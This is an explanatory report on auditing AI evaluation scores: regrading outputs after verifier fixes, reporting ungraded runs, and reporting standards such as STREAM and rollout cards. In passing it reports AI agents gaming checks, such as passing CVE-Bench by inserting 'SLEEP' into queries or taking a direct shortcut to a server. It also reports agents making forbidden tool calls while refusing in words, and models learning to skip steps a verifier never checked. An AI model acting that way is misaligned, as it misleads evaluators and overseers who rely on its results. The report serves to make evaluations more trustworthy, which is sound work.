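The records must distinguish model failures from measurement failures. It helps to give every attempt one of five labels: passed, failed, never graded, unreadable, or grader crashed. Few evaluators publish how many attempts fall under each label. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (*Rollout Cards*, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing agents, and none reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the main score. Most dropped these runs without showing how many, and others included them in the score without saying so.

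Leaving runs out can change a comparison. Masters and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that used the same version of GPT-4o. Out of 500 tasks, one agent submitted no solution for 50 and the other submitted none for 4. Their scores differ by 15.6 points if missing solutions count as failures and by 13.3 if they are left out. Either rule is defensible, but readers need to know how many solutions each agent was missing to interpret the gap.

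Liu proposes printing the graded fraction next to every score. The Generalist's entry on the airline leaderboard would then have read "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%", and few people would have trusted the 0.30. Evaluations should also report the number of unreadable outputs for each model, because an average across models can hide one whose format the verifier can't parse.

Evaluators also need to store the complete outputs, the verdict on each step, and the versions of the verifier and the task data. For an LLM grader, that includes its prompt and replies. Liu adds that evaluators should label each action in an agent's record as the agent's, the simulated user's or the verifier's.

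A transcript alone may not be enough to recalculate a score. *CLAIMRECEIPT* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) considered 12 claims about simulated sales between AI buyers and sellers, such as how much a buyer gained. Transcripts with final scores settled none of the claims, because they left out information needed for scoring, such as the item's private value to the buyer. Full records of each transaction settled six, and adding the experiment's plan and protocol settled all 12. The counts depend on the claims Zhu and Chang chose, but a similar problem would arise if a laboratory stored a model's protocols and lost the rubric.

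Complete records can also reveal violations that the original verifier did not check for. Masters and colleagues reanalysed a public set of 4,855 agent responses that had counted as safe because of their text. In 20.6% of them, the agent had made a forbidden tool call, usually while refusing the request in words.

### Regrading 400 outputs

Suppose a run produces 400 outputs and the verifier passes 208 of them, or 52%. An evaluator reads 50 random passes and 50 random failures, and finds that one pass and 17 failures are wrong. Applying these rates to the whole run gives about 204 good outputs among the passes and 65 among the failures. The true pass rate is therefore around 67%, with a 95% interval of roughly 61% to 74%. Most of the wrongly failed outputs have the same cause, which the evaluator fixes.

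Before regrading, the evaluator makes a read-only copy of the outputs and records a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It also helps to write down which verdicts the fix should change, and in which direction.

The evaluator then grades all 400 outputs with both versions of the verifier. The old version should reproduce the original 208 passes. If it doesn't, something other than the fix has changed, such as a software library, or the LLM grader gives inconsistent verdicts. In this example it does, and the comparison looks like this:

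| | New verifier: pass | New verifier: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old verifier: pass** | 204 | 4 | 208 |
| **Old verifier: fail** | 64 | 128 | 192 |
| **Total** | 268 | 132 | 400 |

The corrected score is 268 out of 400, or 67%. An evaluator who regraded only the failures would miss the four bad passes, add the 64 new passes to the original 208, and report 272, or 68%.

The bias is only one point here, but it is always upward, because regrading only the failures can only add passes. The score would rise even if the new verifier were no better than the old one. For example, if an LLM grader randomly reverses 5% of its verdicts when it grades the same outputs again, regrading the 192 failures would turn about ten into passes and raise the score by more than two points. Regrading everything would also turn about ten passes into failures, so the changes would nearly cancel. Regrading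 only the passes would bias the score downward.

Other bugs cause false passes, which regrading only the failures would miss. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* reports a correction to 4,320 stored episodes in which 1,244 passes became failures and no failure became a pass. The pass rate fell from 94% to 65%, but it would have stayed at 94% if the researchers had regraded only the failures.

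The next step is to read the changed verdicts (68 in the example) and check that each can be traced to the fix. The four new failures need particular attention because they may be corrections or the result of a new bug. In the study of 4,320 episodes, verdicts changed in only one direction. The researchers expected this because the defect had made the verifier read the reference solution's state. A change in an unexpected direction is a reason to stop and inspect the regrade itself.

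Both versions may still share an error, so the evaluator should also read some outputs whose verdicts stayed the same. Reading 30 of the 128 remaining failures and finding no mistakes is some evidence that the verdicts are right, but about ten of the 128 could still be good outputs, enough to change the result by 2.5 points.

For the stored outputs, the effect of the fix is exactly 15 points. To estimate its effect on new outputs of the same kind, let *b* be the number of failures that became passes, *c* the number of passes that became failures, and *n* the total. The standard error of the difference is

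**√[ *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ] / *n***

For the example, this gives 1.9 points and a 95% interval of about 11 to 19 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate runs would give an interval of 8 to 22 points. The paired interval is narrower because both verifiers graded the same outputs.

The published correction should include both scores, the four-way table, the two versions and the changes for each task. Liu recommends that regrading software stop with an error if the results of too many replayed actions don't match the record, which would have prevented the collapsed telecom scores. Liu also suggests putting a machine-readable list of known errors in the dataset, where people who download the data will find the list.

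Sometimes it is right not to publish a corrected score yet. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), a study of how a training method changes models' skills, reports an audit of its own code verifier, done after the first analysis. The verifier had never run the tests for two of the study's benchmarks, so it had credited programs without checking them. The researchers fixed the verifier but withheld the corrected results because their stored regrade came from an earlier version of the code.

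### When regrading is not enough

| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| The verifier graded complete outputs after the run, and the evaluator kept them | Regrade |
| The outputs are missing or incomplete | Rerun |
| Verdicts gave the model feedback, triggered another attempt or ended the episode | Rerun, or resume from the first wrong verdict |
| Developers trained the model on the verdicts | Regrade to correct this model's score; retrain to judge the training method |

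A verifier's feedback can change what the model does next. If the verifier wrongly reports that step 10 is missing, the model may write the step again or rearrange a correct protocol until the verifier accepts it. Regrading can show whether the final protocol is right, but not what the model would have written without the false message.

A model trained on rewards from a faulty verifier may have learned to write in the format the verifier could parse, or to skip a step the verifier never checked. A corrected verifier can still measure that model accurately. But to find out whether the training method works, the developers have to train again with correct rewards.

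For some agent tasks, the verifier needs the state of a database or simulator, which the evaluator may not have saved. Replaying the recorded actions can reconstruct that state without running the model. Jiang accepted a replay of a robot's movements only if it matched the original exactly, which required using the same type of processor.

Reruns are harder to interpret because the model's behaviour also varies. Sediqin and colleagues ran five agents on 108 professional tasks, five times each. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of tasks changed between pass, partial credit and fail across runs. If a score rises after a verifier fix and a rerun, some of the rise may be due to chance.

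Grading the new outputs with both the original and the fixed verifier separates the effect of the fix from the effect of rerunning the model. The difference between the two scores on the same outputs comes from the fix, and any other change from the original result comes from the new run. This still requires access to the same model, which the company may have withdrawn or updated.

### Following the correction through the results

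Other figures, such as averages across tests, breakdowns by protocol length and comparisons between models, usually depend on the corrected score, but fixing the verifier doesn't necessarily fix them all. In *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, six analysis scripts counted any program that passed more than half its tests as a full success. These scripts would have produced wrong results even with correct partial scores from the verifier.

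Auditors should check the explanations in a paper as well as the numbers. If the authors explained a sharp drop at ten steps and fixing the verifier removes that drop, the explanation should be removed too.

The new verifier has to grade every model in a ranking. If one model's outputs no longer exist, its old score belongs in a separate table until someone reruns the model.

Pass marks should normally stay the same when the scores are corrected. If the 400 outputs came from a test of dangerous protocols, and the developer had decided to add safeguards at 60%, correcting the score from 52% to 67% would mean that the developer should add them.

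However, a pass mark may itself depend on the verifier. Some dangerous-capability tests compare a model with human experts or novices who answered the same questions. If the faulty verifier also graded the human answers, the evaluator has to regrade those before comparing the scores. Otherwise regrading would raise the model's score but leave the human score too low, and the model would look more dangerous than it is.

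The last step is to find the decisions that relied on the old score. If a company released a model partly because it scored below 60%, and the corrected score is 60% or higher, the people responsible for the release need to know, even if other evidence still supports it.

### What existing standards cover

Zhu and colleagues introduce the **Agentic Benchmark Checklist**, which covers whether a task tests the intended skill, whether the verifier detects success, and whether the benchmark's developers report its limits. Several items address missed steps. For instance, a text-matching verifier should accept equivalent expressions, and a verifier that compares end states should allow every state that a successful agent could reach. There should also be evidence that an LLM grader is accurate and consistent.

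Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in how they recognised success, seven had flaws in how they set up their tasks, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Most of the errors they measured had raised scores, but one in OSWorld lowered them. Changes to real websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the part that uses the Chrome browser, which cut one agent's score by 28 points.

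Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in websites. To detect one type of attack, the verifier searched the database log for the command `SLEEP`. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its query, even if the database never executed the command, and this inflated performance by 32.5%. On another type of attack, agents passed every trial run, which revealed a second fault. They were supposed to make the website contact a server, but they could contact it directly. Closing this shortcut lowered their success rates by 10%.

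The CVE-Bench case is good evidence that the checklist helps find undeserved passes, but it covers only one benchmark, revised by people who know the checklist well. It also doesn't test whether the checklist finds missed steps. Liu points out that a benchmark can satisfy the checklist while its leaderboard has all the errors found in the airline audit, because those errors arose in the software that ran, recorded and regraded the tests.

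STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, applies to what a company publishes about a test. If an LLM graded the answers, McCaslin and colleagues expect the company to name the model, describe the grading process and say whether anyone compared its grades with those of humans or another model. For full credit, the company must also publish an example of the grading prompt and a measure of agreement. It must state which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether it chose them before the test.

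An evaluation could meet these requirements even if its grader misses a step. In the standard's model answer for human comparison, three experts graded 10% of the responses, and their grades had a correlation of about 0.8 with the LLM's. A grader that missed one step in every response could achieve the same correlation. A company that made no comparison can also get full credit by briefly explaining why. And the three criteria for automatic graders apply only to language models, so they don't cover a program that searches for step numbers.

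Under the example grading prompt, the grader goes through the steps in the response and awards a point for each one that is similar to a step in the reference protocol. It never checks which reference steps are missing, and it could award two points to a response that describes one step twice. If the grader instead looked for each reference step in the response, it would produce the list of missing steps that an audit needs.

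McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM measures the quality of reporting and that a flawed test can comply with it. Adopting it would still have improved on earlier practice. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which predate the standard. Between them, the three reports met 16 of 23 criteria at least in part, but none gave an example question or concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong.

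OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. When the test's developers required the models to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had hidden an improvement in a potentially dangerous skill.

For leaderboards, Jiang proposes a shorter document called an **evaluator version card**, which records the exact versions of the verifier and simulator, the starting conditions and the random seeds. If the robot leaderboard had used such cards, nobody would have had to infer from numerical patterns which verifier had probably scored 26 of its 30 entries. A card isn't enough to correct a score, because that requires the outputs.

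The rollout card, an evidence record that Masters and colleagues propose, contains the record of each run, the rules that turned it into a score, and a list of what each rule left out. When they rescored stored outputs, changing only the rule moved scores by up to 20.9 points. The largest change came from a stricter definition of success in a machine-learning contest, not from a bug. On two simpler tests, changing the rule moved scores by a point or less.

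Zhu and Chang's **ClaimReceipt** system also shows when runs are missing. The evaluator signs a list of planned runs before starting, and each run must produce a signed record. The software then rates each claim as "pass", "invalid" or "inconclusive". In a trial with 30 planned runs, removing one final record made the coverage check inconclusive. Removing the private data left coverage intact but made the economic claims inconclusive. A leaderboard that stored a zero in both cases would not have shown this difference.

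In the prototype, one operator held all the signing keys, and the system can't detect a run that nobody registered. It also recalculates scores with the recorded scoring program, so a verifier that misses step 10 would miss it again and the receipt would confirm the wrong score. Auditors can use the evidence records, but they still have to test the verifier.

Government guidance is less specific so far. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to report uncertainty, limitations and potential sources of error. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted practices for automated benchmark tests and took public comments until the end of March 2026.

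### Cost, confidentiality and old scores

Most of the automatic checks take little time or computation. Liu audited two leaderboards in a few days without running a model. ClaimReceipt added 0.021% to the model's running time and 9.9 kilobytes per transaction, although the records of long agent runs would be much larger. The main burden is expert time. If a biologist needs eight minutes per protocol, reading 100 of them takes more than 13 hours, and a new model or output format may require another sample. That seems a modest amount of work for a test that could affect a release decision.

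Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle, because the outputs of a dangerous-capability test may themselves be dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms in the published report that it received them. ClaimReceipt encrypts private evidence so that only an auditor can read it. Either arrangement would let someone outside the company regrade the outputs, but confirming that the details exist does not test the verifier. Companies can safely publish much of what readers need, including the graded fraction, the verifier's error rates and the four-way table of old and new verdicts, because these would not help anyone make a pathogen.

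Scores from a corrected verifier also can't be compared directly with older scores. Masters and colleagues cite two evaluation programs that gave the same LLaMA-65B model 63.7% and 48.8% on the knowledge test MMLU. Neither project published the outputs, so nobody can convert one score into the other. Keeping a faulty verifier so that scores stay comparable would preserve its errors, which may not affect every model equally.

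Evaluators can run both versions of the verifier on new models for a while to show readers the typical difference. Subtracting that difference from old scores is risky, however, because it varies by agent. In the correction of 4,320 episodes, the average drop was 28.8 points, but individual agents lost between 24.0 and 33.6. Subtracting the average from every score would have left some wrong by nearly five points, enough to change the order of agents with similar results.
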